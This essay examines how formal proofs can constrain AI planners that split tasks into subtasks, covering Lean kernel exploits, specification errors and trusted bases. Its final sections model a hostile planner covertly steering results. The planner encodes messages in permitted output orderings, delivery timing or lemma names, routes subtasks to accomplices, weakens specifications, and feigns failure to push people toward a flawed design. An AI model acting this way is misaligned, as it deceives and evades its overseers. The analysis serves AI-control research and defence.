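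A failed search doesn't show whether a working decomposition exists. The system left 162 theorems unproved. For 47 of them, random tests found an input on which the program violated its specification, so no decomposition could have worked. In 24 of these cases, GPT-5.2 had written the program and the researchers had checked it by hand. For the other 115, the experiment doesn't determine whether the theorem is false, or true and provable by a split that the model didn't find.

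### Making splits easier to write

Some failures come from bad syntax rather than a bad plan. Models have seen few proofs in TLA+, a language for specifying systems such as distributed protocols, and often get the syntax wrong. In *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, Zhou and Tripakis therefore ask the model only for the subtasks, each as a list of assumptions and a statement to prove. Ordinary software turns these into TLA+, checks that together they imply the goal, and tries to prove each one automatically. If the software can't prove a subtask, the model splits it again.

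The evaluation covered 119 theorems, 93 from mathematics and 26 about distributed protocols, and used six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method consistently did better than asking the models for whole proofs. It suits an untrusted planner because the model never writes the part of the file that defines what has to be proved.

A decomposition can also come from a failed proof. *Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a complete proof for the proof assistant Coq. The tool keeps the parts that work, replaces the broken parts with placeholders, and repeats the process on each placeholder. In the main experiments, mostly with GPT-4, it proved 48% of the theorems in one test set and 38% in another, compared with 25% and 19% for a single model that reasoned before writing its proof. The average cost was $1.25 per run.

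Kasibatla and colleagues then helped the tool by giving it a proof's structure or the lemmas the proof needs. Across the runs with and without this help, the tool proved 58% of the theorems in the first set and 55% in the second. A good plan therefore helped a lot, especially on the second set, but more than 40% of the theorems in each set remained unproved. GPT-4 is far behind current models, which may need less help with both the plan and its parts.

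In the SLED-IFV tests on computer chips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was worse at finding the difficult part of a problem than at choosing a kind of split.

### Plans with thousands of lemmas

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described Claude Code, then a new coding agent from Anthropic, as surprisingly good at individual proof steps but dependent on a human "project manager". In August 2026, Claude agents managed a far larger project mostly by themselves.

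Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of a project in which AI agents formalized the theorem's proof. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other mathematics or Lean. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements, and proved them. After eleven days they had a complete proof with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Anthropic estimates that the project used about six billion output tokens, from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

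The agents tracked their statements on a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose researchers helped build it, says the statements form a tree linked by Lean proofs. These links serve as composition proofs, so agents can work on many branches at once and nobody has to check by hand that the branches fit together. The platform also keeps a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents can find and reuse results that others have proved.

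Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. Random tests can do this check for simple programs but not for most statements in advanced number theory. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's planned proof. The second agent dropped the plan but noted that the statement might still be true.

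The agents were worse at judging how hard a subtask was. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the proof needed Ribet's theorem, which had been estimated to take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan listed an estimate of one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for a theorem by Barry Mazur. The agents finished it that evening. Because they could keep changing the plan, bad estimates did little damage. On the seventh day, they rearranged the tree so thoroughly that it temporarily contained fewer theorems. By the end, they had proved only about 800 theorems that the final proof didn't use.

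This was an easier test of planning than its size suggests, because mathematicians had already found the main steps. The agents followed a later exposition of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's proof, and took the opening from a plan written at Imperial College London for the same purpose. A planner with a new task has no such guide. Similarly, Li and colleagues point out that models have read a great deal about how mathematicians prove theorems but very little about how to prove a program correct.

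### Proofs about software in use

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs.

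A fuzz test runs one entry point of a library on many inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem about all inputs under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 entry points that the program exits normally on any such input, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 per entry point.

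Starting from existing tests makes it easy to decide what to prove, and the AI that writes the proofs doesn't make that decision. The resulting specification is weak, because a program that never crashes can still give wrong results. But the theorems were strong enough to expose bugs that had gone undetected for years, and Claude then patched them.

EconoTimes also notes that the theorems describe a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves, while most computers and phones use other processors. It adds that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the same libraries. The figure of 239 is a count of successes, so it doesn't give a success rate. Anthropic published specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, as well as proofs for targets that needed no code changes.

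*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes Google DeepMind's in-depth work on a single library, `libsignal`, which implements the Signal messaging protocol. A person and an AI agent wrote the specifications together, and a team of other agents then searched for proofs without human help. Each proof had to pass a check by Lean's kernel against the approved specification. The theorems go well beyond the absence of crashes and include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages.

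They are also the first proofs to connect protocol-level security guarantees with the unmodified machine code of a widely used implementation. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs take as given about 26,000 lines that describe the processor's behaviour and define "secure".

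## What must people still read and trust?

Somebody has to read the description of the processor and the definition of "secure", because a mistake in either could mean that the proof doesn't show `libsignal` is secure. Lean's kernel checks the millions of lines of the proof itself, so people don't have to read them.

Subtask contracts are formal statements too. An untrusted AI wrote them, and a large plan may have thousands. If people had to check each one by hand, the composition proof would save them little work.

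### Why nobody has to read the contracts in the middle

Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who builds verified systems, argues in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that people don't need to read such statements. His argument concerns computer systems built in layers. A programmer writes an application in some language, a compiler translates it into machine code, and a processor runs the machine code. Each pair of neighbouring layers shares a specification. For example, the programmer relies on the language's definition, and the compiler must produce machine code that behaves as the definition requires.

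These shared specifications look like a serious weakness because a mistake in one can invalidate the whole proof, and they can be much longer than the application's specification. The definition of a popular programming language fills a book, while a page may be enough to specify a small program.

The weakness disappears if a single theorem covers all the layers. Let $p$ be the program, $comp$ the compiler and $S$ the top-level specification. Write $[p]_L$ for the behaviours that the language definition $L$ allows for $p$, and $[m]_M$ for the behaviours that the machine definition $M$ allows for machine code $m$. Then

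$$[p]_L \subseteq S \quad\text{and}\quad [comp(q)]_M \subseteq [q]_L \text{ for every program } q$$

together imply

$$[comp(p)]_M \subseteq S$$

The language definition $L$ is only a lemma and does not appear in the conclusion. If its guarantees to programmers were too strong, the proof about the compiler would fail, and if they were too weak, the proof about the program would fail. When both proofs succeed, any mistakes left in $L$ have no effect on whether $S$ holds. A proof about the processor would eliminate $M$ in the same way, and people would then have to trust only the specifications at the top and bottom of the stack.

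Like $L$, a subtask contract doesn't appear in the final theorem, which for the sorting task is `∀ l, Spec l (sortRecords l)`, where `sortRecords` is the finished program. If a contract is too weak or impossible to meet, one of the proofs fails. If it is merely odd, the proofs may still succeed, but the finished program still sorts the list.

As Chlipala points out, a surviving mistake can still do harm in ways the theorem doesn't cover. A halving contract might require the first part to contain exactly one record. The recursive plan would then be correct but very slow on long lists, and `Spec` doesn't include running time.

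### What the argument requires

Every layer needs a proof. If one worker only tests its program, its contract stays in the final theorem as an assumption, and people have to read it and decide whether to believe it.

The proofs also have to use the same $L$. Engineers often verify different layers with different tools, each with its own specification language, so somebody has to write the shared specification twice, and the two versions may disagree. Chlipala illustrates the danger with undefined behaviour in C. C forbids some operations, such as reading the 101st element of a sequence of 100. If a program does this anyway, the compiler may make it do anything, so compiler writers don't have to plan for such programs when they speed up code.

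Suppose the merge worker writes its program in C. When one half runs out, the program reads the position just past the end and relies on getting a key larger than any real one. The program's verification tool defines such a read to return that key, while the proof about the compiler treats it as undefined. Both proofs are valid, but the compiled program may lose records or skip safety checks. In the notation above, the program's proof uses definition $L_1$ and the compiler's proof uses a different one, $L_2$, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

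Chlipala's remedy is to do all the proofs in one proof system, with one definition of each interface, so that one of the two proofs has to fail. A planner that gives subtasks to teams with different verifiers loses this protection unless somebody also proves that the two versions of each shared contract agree.

Chlipala and his colleagues have built two small systems this way. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) describes a lightbulb that people switch on and off over the internet. One proof covers all its digital parts, from the application down to the processor, which runs on a reconfigurable chip. Earlier projects of this kind made the task easier, for instance by inventing simplified instruction sets.

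The other system opens and closes the door of a Lego garage. Its proof covers the software but not the processor. The software does more than the first system's, including running a cryptographic protocol that lets only the holder of a private key move the door. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, judge such projects by how many layers the proof covers, how varied the tools are, and how little of the tools' own code people have to trust. They used very different methods of reasoning for different parts, so a common proof system doesn't force everyone to work the same way. The specification of the whole system mentions only machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves. The description of machine code is the bottom layer, and people have to trust it because there is no proof that the processor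 follows it.

### The trusted base

For a planner's finished sorting program, the trusted base contains:

- **The top-level specification and every definition it uses.** These include `Spec`, `Ordered`, `Record` and the library's definition of a permutation.
- **The axioms.** Ordinary Lean proofs use up to three, which cover equality between equivalent statements, the construction of quotients, and the axiom of choice. People also have to trust the logic itself. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner that logics of this kind and standard set theory can each express the other, if set theory gets some extra axioms about very large infinite sets.
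- **The environment assumptions.** For example, the processor behaves as described, the memory is large enough, and nothing else changes the list during the sort.
- **The proof checker**, together with the compiler, the runtime library and the hardware it depends on.
- **The link between the proved program and the one that runs.** If an AI reads a program and writes a Lean version of it, the proof is about the Lean version.

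The last item is a common weakness. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which Claude had to model Etcd's implementation of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude largely reproduced the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, recommend translating the code mechanically, using a formal definition of the programming language.

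If the argument about the trusted base is right, bugs in verified systems should turn up in the trusted base or in parts that nobody verified. An experiment from April 2026 supports this. Ten AI agents had written `lean-zip`, a compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tested the library with standard bug-finding tools. The agent received the code without its proofs or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up early.

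In about 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find one in Lean's runtime library that affected every version of Lean up to then. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash `lean-zip`'s archive reader, for which nobody had written any theorems. The post compares this with tests of C compilers that Yang and colleagues published in 2011. They found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages of the CompCert compiler, but some in its unverified front end. Both cases fit the prediction, though two cases are not many and tests can miss bugs.

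The compression theorem also shows how much a specification can leave out, because the theorem on its own would hold for a compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged.

### When the proof checker is wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` and passed the Lean kernel. The conjecture is that any number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

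Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, traces the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) to data types defined in terms of themselves through another type. To process such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Parameters that the definition never used disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them. An ill-formed expression in that position led to a proof of `False`, from which any statement can be proved. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

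Lean's normal interface would have caught the ill-formed expression, but the exploit sent the definition straight to the kernel. An untrusted planner could do that too. According to the Lean release notes (2026), the exploit worked even through Comparator, the tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

The disproof also passed a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written independently in Rust. The copy of nanoda was a week old and still had an unrelated bug that its developers had just fixed. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

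Lawrence Paulson, who first developed the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence for second checkers. An AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's statement may still be accurate, because nobody had relied on a false proof in those cases. But an attacker who used only those mistakes would have failed against nanoda, and an up-to-date nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz disproof.

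The longer-term fix is to prove the checkers correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision by Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` if that set theory is consistent. A compiler bug could still make con-leche run incorrectly, so Breitner had an AI translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's. One command runs a proof through all the checkers.

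People still have to trust the official kernel, because it checked the proof about con-leche, and a fault in it could in principle have let a false proof through. They also have to trust the set theory. De Moura warns that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to the billion-line proofs that some Lean users are now proposing.

It is uncertain whether an AI would exploit such a bug on its own. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try it without being asked. But AI systems have become very good at finding these bugs, and a planner with its own aims would have a reason to look for them. Running several up-to-date checkers takes little effort by comparison. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

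### Four questions for AI-written Lean

The Xena Project is a blog by and for mathematicians who use Lean. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends four questions about any AI-written proof, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists in brief:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
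4. Does a second kernel agree?

Software can answer all but the first question, given enough computing power. The post's author ran out of memory when compiling the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. They also ran the code in a sandbox, because unknown code might delete files.

The first question needs a person who knows Lean. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

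```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it because it is false.

A successful proof is therefore evidence against mistakes that make a statement too strong, but not against those that make it too weak. If `Ordered` required each key to be strictly smaller than the next, no program could sort a list with two equal keys, and the project would stall until someone noticed the mistake. But if `Spec` lacked its permutation clause, every proof would still succeed.

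This difference matters when a statement is too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena Project post's author has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The author considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But the proof could still succeed if a definition accidentally admitted too many groups.

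The Lean code that accompanies a paper sometimes doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code proves something else, such as an intermediate result. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these papers proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did. Comparator prevents this mistake if people supply the theorem statement.

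### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

Even when people understand every line of a specification, it may not give them what they want. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson analysed this problem in the 1990s, in work on how engineers should write requirements. A requirement $R$ describes what people want to be true in the world. A specification $S$ describes only what the machine does at its boundary with the world. Domain knowledge $D$ connects the two:

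$$D, S \vdash R$$

Suppose a company sorts its customers by account number because it wants to write to its longest-standing customers first. $S$ is that the list is in order of account number, $R$ is that customers who joined earlier come earlier, and $D$ is that the company issued account numbers in the order customers joined. If the company once took over a competitor and gave the competitor's customers new numbers, $D$ is false. The program still meets $S$ and every proof is valid, but the letters go out in the wrong order.

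People can state $D$ and $R$ formally and prove that $D$ and $S$ imply $R$. Chlipala's argument then applies one level higher. $R$ becomes the top-level specification and $S$ becomes a lemma, so a mistake in $S$ that matters for $R$ will make a proof fail. People now have to judge $R$, which is closer than $S$ to what they care about. They also have to check $D$ by looking at how the company really numbered its customers, because no proof can settle whether $D$ is true.

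### Prose that doesn't match the proof

People who can't read Lean will want an explanation in ordinary language. Lean's kernel doesn't check that explanation, which can differ from the proof even when both come from the same source.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It consists of a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the prose is wrong. They show that the Lean proof uses a different argument in places, so readers can't rely on it to check the paper's intermediate steps.

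One lemma bounds the derivatives of a function $N^{-1}F$, obtained by solving an equation, in terms of the derivatives of the input $F$. Where the paper needs four extra derivatives of $F$, the Lean version needs five:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

The Lean lemma is weaker because it requires control over more derivatives to reach the same conclusion. The difference comes from how each proof shows that an infinite sum is finite. The paper and the Lean code also use different methods to prove different bounds on a term that involves the fluid's pressure.

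A smaller experiment shows how an AI can repair an argument while translating it. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$. The proof used the wrong factorisation, $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct one, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. An AI has an incentive to make such repairs if it succeeds whenever its code compiles.

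Such differences don't weaken the guarantee on a planner's work, because the lemmas are intermediate steps and the final theorem holds whichever version of a lemma the proof uses. The differences do matter to anyone who reads the planner's prose summary instead of the specification. For example, a summary might say that the merge step keeps records with equal keys in their original order when no contract requires it.

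Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. Their claim covers all possible texts, so it rules out a universal translator with guaranteed accuracy. People can still agree on what one particular specification means, especially if it is short.

### Can a specification describe safety in the physical world?

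Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply proofs far beyond software. Secure hardware in drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips would check a proof that an action obeys the rules before allowing it. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use an AI to design a deadly virus, pay a laboratory to make it, and release it from drones. The hardware would block every stage of this plan because there would be no proof that it was safe.

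They acknowledge that some requirements are very hard to formalise, giving "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example. They would start with easier ones, such as a rule that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They think even partial success would be valuable, because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

Critics reply that some simple-sounding requirements are far beyond anyone's ability to formalize. A rule against helping terrorists spread viruses needs mathematical definitions of "virus", "terrorist" and "help" in terms of an AI's inputs and outputs. One critic considers a much easier task, defining when a picture shows a dog. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about three million numbers, and nobody knows how to write down which combinations count as a dog. The best available definition is whatever a neural network has learned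 to compute, so a proof that relies on it is no more reliable than the network.

Supporters answer that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. For example, software shouldn't reveal private data, and cars and planes shouldn't crash into things. Detailed simulations could help people choose such rules and find gaps in them.

Zave and Jackson's relation helps show where the two sides disagree. The rule about credentials is easy to specify, but a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials. People want only authorised users to get in, which follows from the rule only if nobody else has a password. Likewise, the garage-door proof covers which messages can move the door. The claims that only the owner has the key and that nobody will use a crowbar are assumptions about the world.

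A DNA synthesiser could provably reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but whether an unlisted sequence is dangerous depends on biology that nobody can yet put into a formula. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument therefore holds where a machine can observe everything the rule mentions, but the critics are right about rules that depend on meaning, intention or poorly understood science. Many of the rules that would matter most in a catastrophe depend on these things, so proofs can strengthen particular safeguards but don't yet offer the general guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro hope for.

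Chlipala points out that verified computer systems assume perfect knowledge of the layer beneath them, whereas an AI agent in the real world has to cope with uncertainty, and perhaps with a platform that an enemy controls.

### When an AI drafts the top-level specification

Large tasks need long specifications, and people will be tempted to let an AI write them too. Tegmark and Omohundro would allow an AI only to assist with the writing.

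People have good reason to be careful with the top-level specification because, unlike a subtask contract, it has no proof above it that would fail if it were too weak. As Tolmach and Klaus point out, an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove. If the planner wrote both the specification and the contracts, it could drop the permutation clause from both, and the customer could receive a program that returns an empty list, along with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

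Mistakes are common even without bad intentions. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test that asked an AI system to translate the deliberately false step "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$" (the correct value is 45). The system declared $x$ to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, the false step became provable. They also cite an AI agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. In another study, AI-written specifications for Rust programs accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and language models acting as judges missed a quarter of such failures.

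Carefully comparing the formal statement with the original request can catch some of these mistakes. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematical research into Lean, instructs its AI to go through the English text clause by clause and find the part of the formal statement that expresses each one. The AI then looks for anything in the formal statement that isn't in the English. In the sorting task, the first check would match "every record" to the permutation clause, and the second would find an assumption that the input is already in order, since nothing in the request corresponds to it.

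This works for an AI that makes honest mistakes. A hostile one could falsely report that every clause matches, so people, or an AI with no stake in the result, have to make the comparison. A missing clause is also harder to notice than a wrong one. If people list what they need in plain words before they see the draft, a missing permutation clause will show up as an item on their list that nothing in the draft matches.

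## How much can the planner still steer?

Even if people have found every mistake in the specification, the composition proof is valid, and every worker has proved that it met its contract, the planner could still choose among all the results and plans that the specification allows. This set is its remaining freedom, and its steering power is its ability to use that freedom to achieve its goals.

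Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, considers the extreme case of an AI that wants to destroy human civilisation and can reach people only through a filter, such as one that blocks everything except valid proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano points out that a valid proof could still contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the AI more influence. A commenter on the post describes the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

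### Counting the allowed results

If a specification allows $N$ results and the planner can deliver any of them, its choice can carry a message of up to $\log_2 N$ bits. The planner can't send anything with one allowed result and can send a single yes or no with two. Each further bit requires twice as many results.

Suppose a company sorts 1,000 customer records by postcode, and ten customers share each of 100 postcodes. The specification requires the postcodes to be in order but allows any order within a postcode. If no two records are identical, ten records have $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders. The whole list therefore has $(10!)^{100}$ correct outputs, and

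$$\log_2 (10!)^{100} = 100 \times \log_2 3{,}628{,}800 \approx 2{,}179 \text{ bits}$$

That is enough for 272 characters of text. The planner and an accomplice could agree in advance on a numbering of the orders, and the accomplice would then need only the sorted list to read the text.

The choice can also do harm without anyone decoding it. If the company sends a voucher to the first five customers in each postcode, the planner decides who gets one. There are 252 ways to choose five customers out of ten, so across 100 postcodes the planner can choose among $252^{100}$ sets of winners, which is about 798 bits. The other 1,381 bits affect only the order among the winners and among the losers, which may not matter.

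The number of allowed results also determines whether the planner is likely to find one with a rare flaw. Suppose each of $N$ results independently has a hidden flaw with probability $p$, and the planner can recognise it. One result is free of the flaw with probability $1-p$, and all of them are with probability $(1-p)^N$. The probability that the planner has at least one flawed result to choose from is therefore

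$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For small $p$, this is close to $1-e^{-pN}$, which is 63% when $N = 1/p$. Roughly, a planner with $b$ bits of freedom can find a flaw that occurs once in $2^b$ results.

For example, one list in a billion might crash the program that prints the company's letters. If only one postcode had ties, the planner would have 3.6 million lists to choose from, and the probability that one of them causes the crash would be about 0.4%. With ties in two postcodes, it would have 13 trillion lists and would almost certainly find one that crashes the program.

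The formula doesn't include the time and computing power the search takes. One planner may have to test a billion lists, while another that understands the bug can construct a bad list directly. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm is possible. A specification that allows only two results is dangerous if one of them is a disaster, and allowing $2^{2179}$ results is harmless if nobody cares which one they get.

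### Choices that come with splitting the task

So far the count covers only the finished list. A planner also chooses the contracts, the workers, and what they build on the way.

A composition proof shows that the contracts are sufficient, but they may demand much more than the task needs. Lean accepts this theorem for any additional demand `Extra`:

```lean
theorem extra_ok (input output : List Record)
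    (Extra : List Record → Prop)
    (h : Spec input output ∧ Extra output) :
    Spec input output := h.1
```

The planner could require the merge worker to put certain customers first within each postcode. An honest worker would do so and prove that it had, with no way of knowing that the company never asked for this. Chlipala's argument that nobody has to read the contracts in the middle still holds for everything the specification requires, but not for choices the specification leaves open, which a contract can settle without anyone noticing.

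If the specification allows $N_S$ results and the planner's contracts leave $N_C$ of them, the freedom divides into two parts:

$$\log_2 N_S = \log_2 \frac{N_S}{N_C} + \log_2 N_C$$

The first part is what the planner has decided, and the second is what it has left to the workers. If extra clauses fix the order in 60 of the 100 postcodes, the planner has decided about 1,307 bits and left 872 to the workers.

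A planner can steer without suspicious clauses by choosing who does the work. Under the original merge contract, the merge worker may arrange ties in any order, regardless of what the sorters did. The merge worker therefore controls all 2,179 bits, and the planner can give that subtask to a copy of itself or to an accomplice. In a larger plan, the choice of workers also gives the planner considerable freedom. With 1,000 subtasks and ten workers who can each do any of them, there are $10^{1000}$ possible assignments, or about 3,322 bits.

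The plan can also leave behind something nobody requested. Suppose one worker loads the customer records into a searchable database, and another reads the sorted list from it. The list is correct, but the database remains. Van Lamsweerde's minimality condition doesn't exclude the database, because the last step needs it. In a large engineering project, the by-product could be a powerful program or a new laboratory, and it could matter more than the requested result.

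The planner can also choose how much time and other resources a program uses, unless the specification limits them. It could give some customers a sort that splits the list into equal halves and others a much slower one that splits off a single record at a time. It can also send a message through the time of delivery. If it can deliver at any millisecond within a given minute, it has 60,000 moments to choose from, enough to encode about 16 bits. The names of lemmas and the comments in a proof don't affect its validity, so they can also contain messages to anyone who reads them.

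When such choices are independent, their numbers of options multiply and their bits add. So a specification that permits exactly one output can still leave the planner a lot of freedom.

Finally, the planner can report that it found no plan. If people give it 20 tasks, it can choose which ones to solve, and the pattern of successes and failures can carry up to 20 bits. The planner can also use failures to push people towards a particular option. Suppose a company would accept any of eight designs for a security system, and the planner knows of a weakness in one of them. The planner could report that it can't find a plan for the other seven. The company would then adopt the weak design, believing it had no alternative.

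People would struggle to catch this, because they have no general way to confirm that no plan exists, and an honest search often fails too.

### Elliptic curves that pass every test

The standards for elliptic-curve cryptography show how much someone can gain from choices that look harmless. This cryptography lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public network. Each party picks a secret number, multiplies a public point on a curve by it, and sends the result. Each then multiplies the point it received by its own secret number, and both arrive at the same point. An eavesdropper would have to work out a secret number from one of the points sent, which is supposed to be infeasible on a good curve.

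Most people use a few standard curves, so somebody has to choose them. Many have the form $y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b$ modulo a large prime, and differ in the prime and in $b$.

*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) considers what a saboteur could achieve by choosing the elliptic curve for a cryptographic standard. The saboteur secretly knows how to break a small fraction of the curves that pass all public security tests. The public accepts a curve if it passes the tests and comes with a plausible justification. The planner is in the same position, since it could propose subtasks that meet the specification but contain a hidden flaw.

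The researchers had no real weakness to exploit, so as a stand-in they looked for curves whose coefficients contained a chosen pattern, usually the hexadecimal digits BADA55.

Some official curves, including one from France and one from China, came with no justification. If none is required, the saboteur can try one curve after another. Bernstein and colleagues took 78 minutes on a single processor core to find a curve that contained their pattern and passed the tests.

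NIST, the US standards agency, published its curves with seeds. Anyone can put a seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, and check that the output leads to the coefficient $b$. Nobody can work backwards from a chosen $b$ to a seed, but a saboteur can try many seeds and publish one that gives a weak curve. Bernstein and colleagues looked for a coefficient beginning with BADA55EC, which happens about once in four billion hashes. They found one within seven hours on a cluster of 41 graphics cards, and the curve also passed the security tests.

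A German consortium called Brainpool distrusted unexplained seeds and took its own from the digits of $\pi$ and $e$, but somebody still had to choose the procedure. Bernstein and colleagues considered 17 constants and their reciprocals, ten hash functions, nine ways of adding a counter, six input lengths, and several other details. Each option is easy to defend, and together they gave about a million ($2^{20}$) procedures. Including further options that the researchers didn't try would bring the number above $2^{30}$.

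One of the million procedures starts from $\cos(1)$ and is simpler than Brainpool's. It produces a curve with the digits BADA55 in a coefficient, which would happen by chance in about one in 131,000 curves. The researchers published a second such curve, starting from $e$, partly to show that they had picked the pattern beforehand.

Others have proposed skipping hash functions and taking the smallest coefficient that passes the tests. Bernstein and colleagues counted 294,912 defensible versions of this rule, because people can disagree about the size and shape of the prime, the form of the curve, and what "smallest" means. If the public insists on the fastest curve instead, the saboteur has fewer than 960 choices, since anyone can measure speed.

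The formula for hidden flaws turns these counts into probabilities, if each choice gives an independent curve:

| What the public accepts | Number of choices | Chance of finding a flaw that affects 1 curve in 100,000 | Chance of finding a flaw that affects 1 curve in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curve derived from a natural constant | about 1,050,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| The smallest suitable coefficient | 294,912 | 95% | 26% |
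| The fastest curve | under 960 | under 1% | under 0.1% |

Bernstein and colleagues found that people who see one such procedure usually notice only a few of the details that could have been different, and can't believe there are a million alternatives. A large plan has even more of these details, and people are no more likely to notice them.

People may also fail to check choices they could check. Bernstein and colleagues discovered that Brainpool's published procedure doesn't produce most of Brainpool's published curves. A later document gave a procedure that does, but the researchers found no public mention of the discrepancy.

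They say they are not accusing anyone of sabotaging a standard. They also know of no proposal that reduces the choice to a single curve. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda similarly argues that no choice is objectively best and that people can argue rationally for many different ones.

### How the NIST seeds were made

NIST's seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied them for a standard NIST adopted in 2000 and gave no explanation. Each seed has 160 bits, so only the NSA's computing power would have limited a search for a weak curve.

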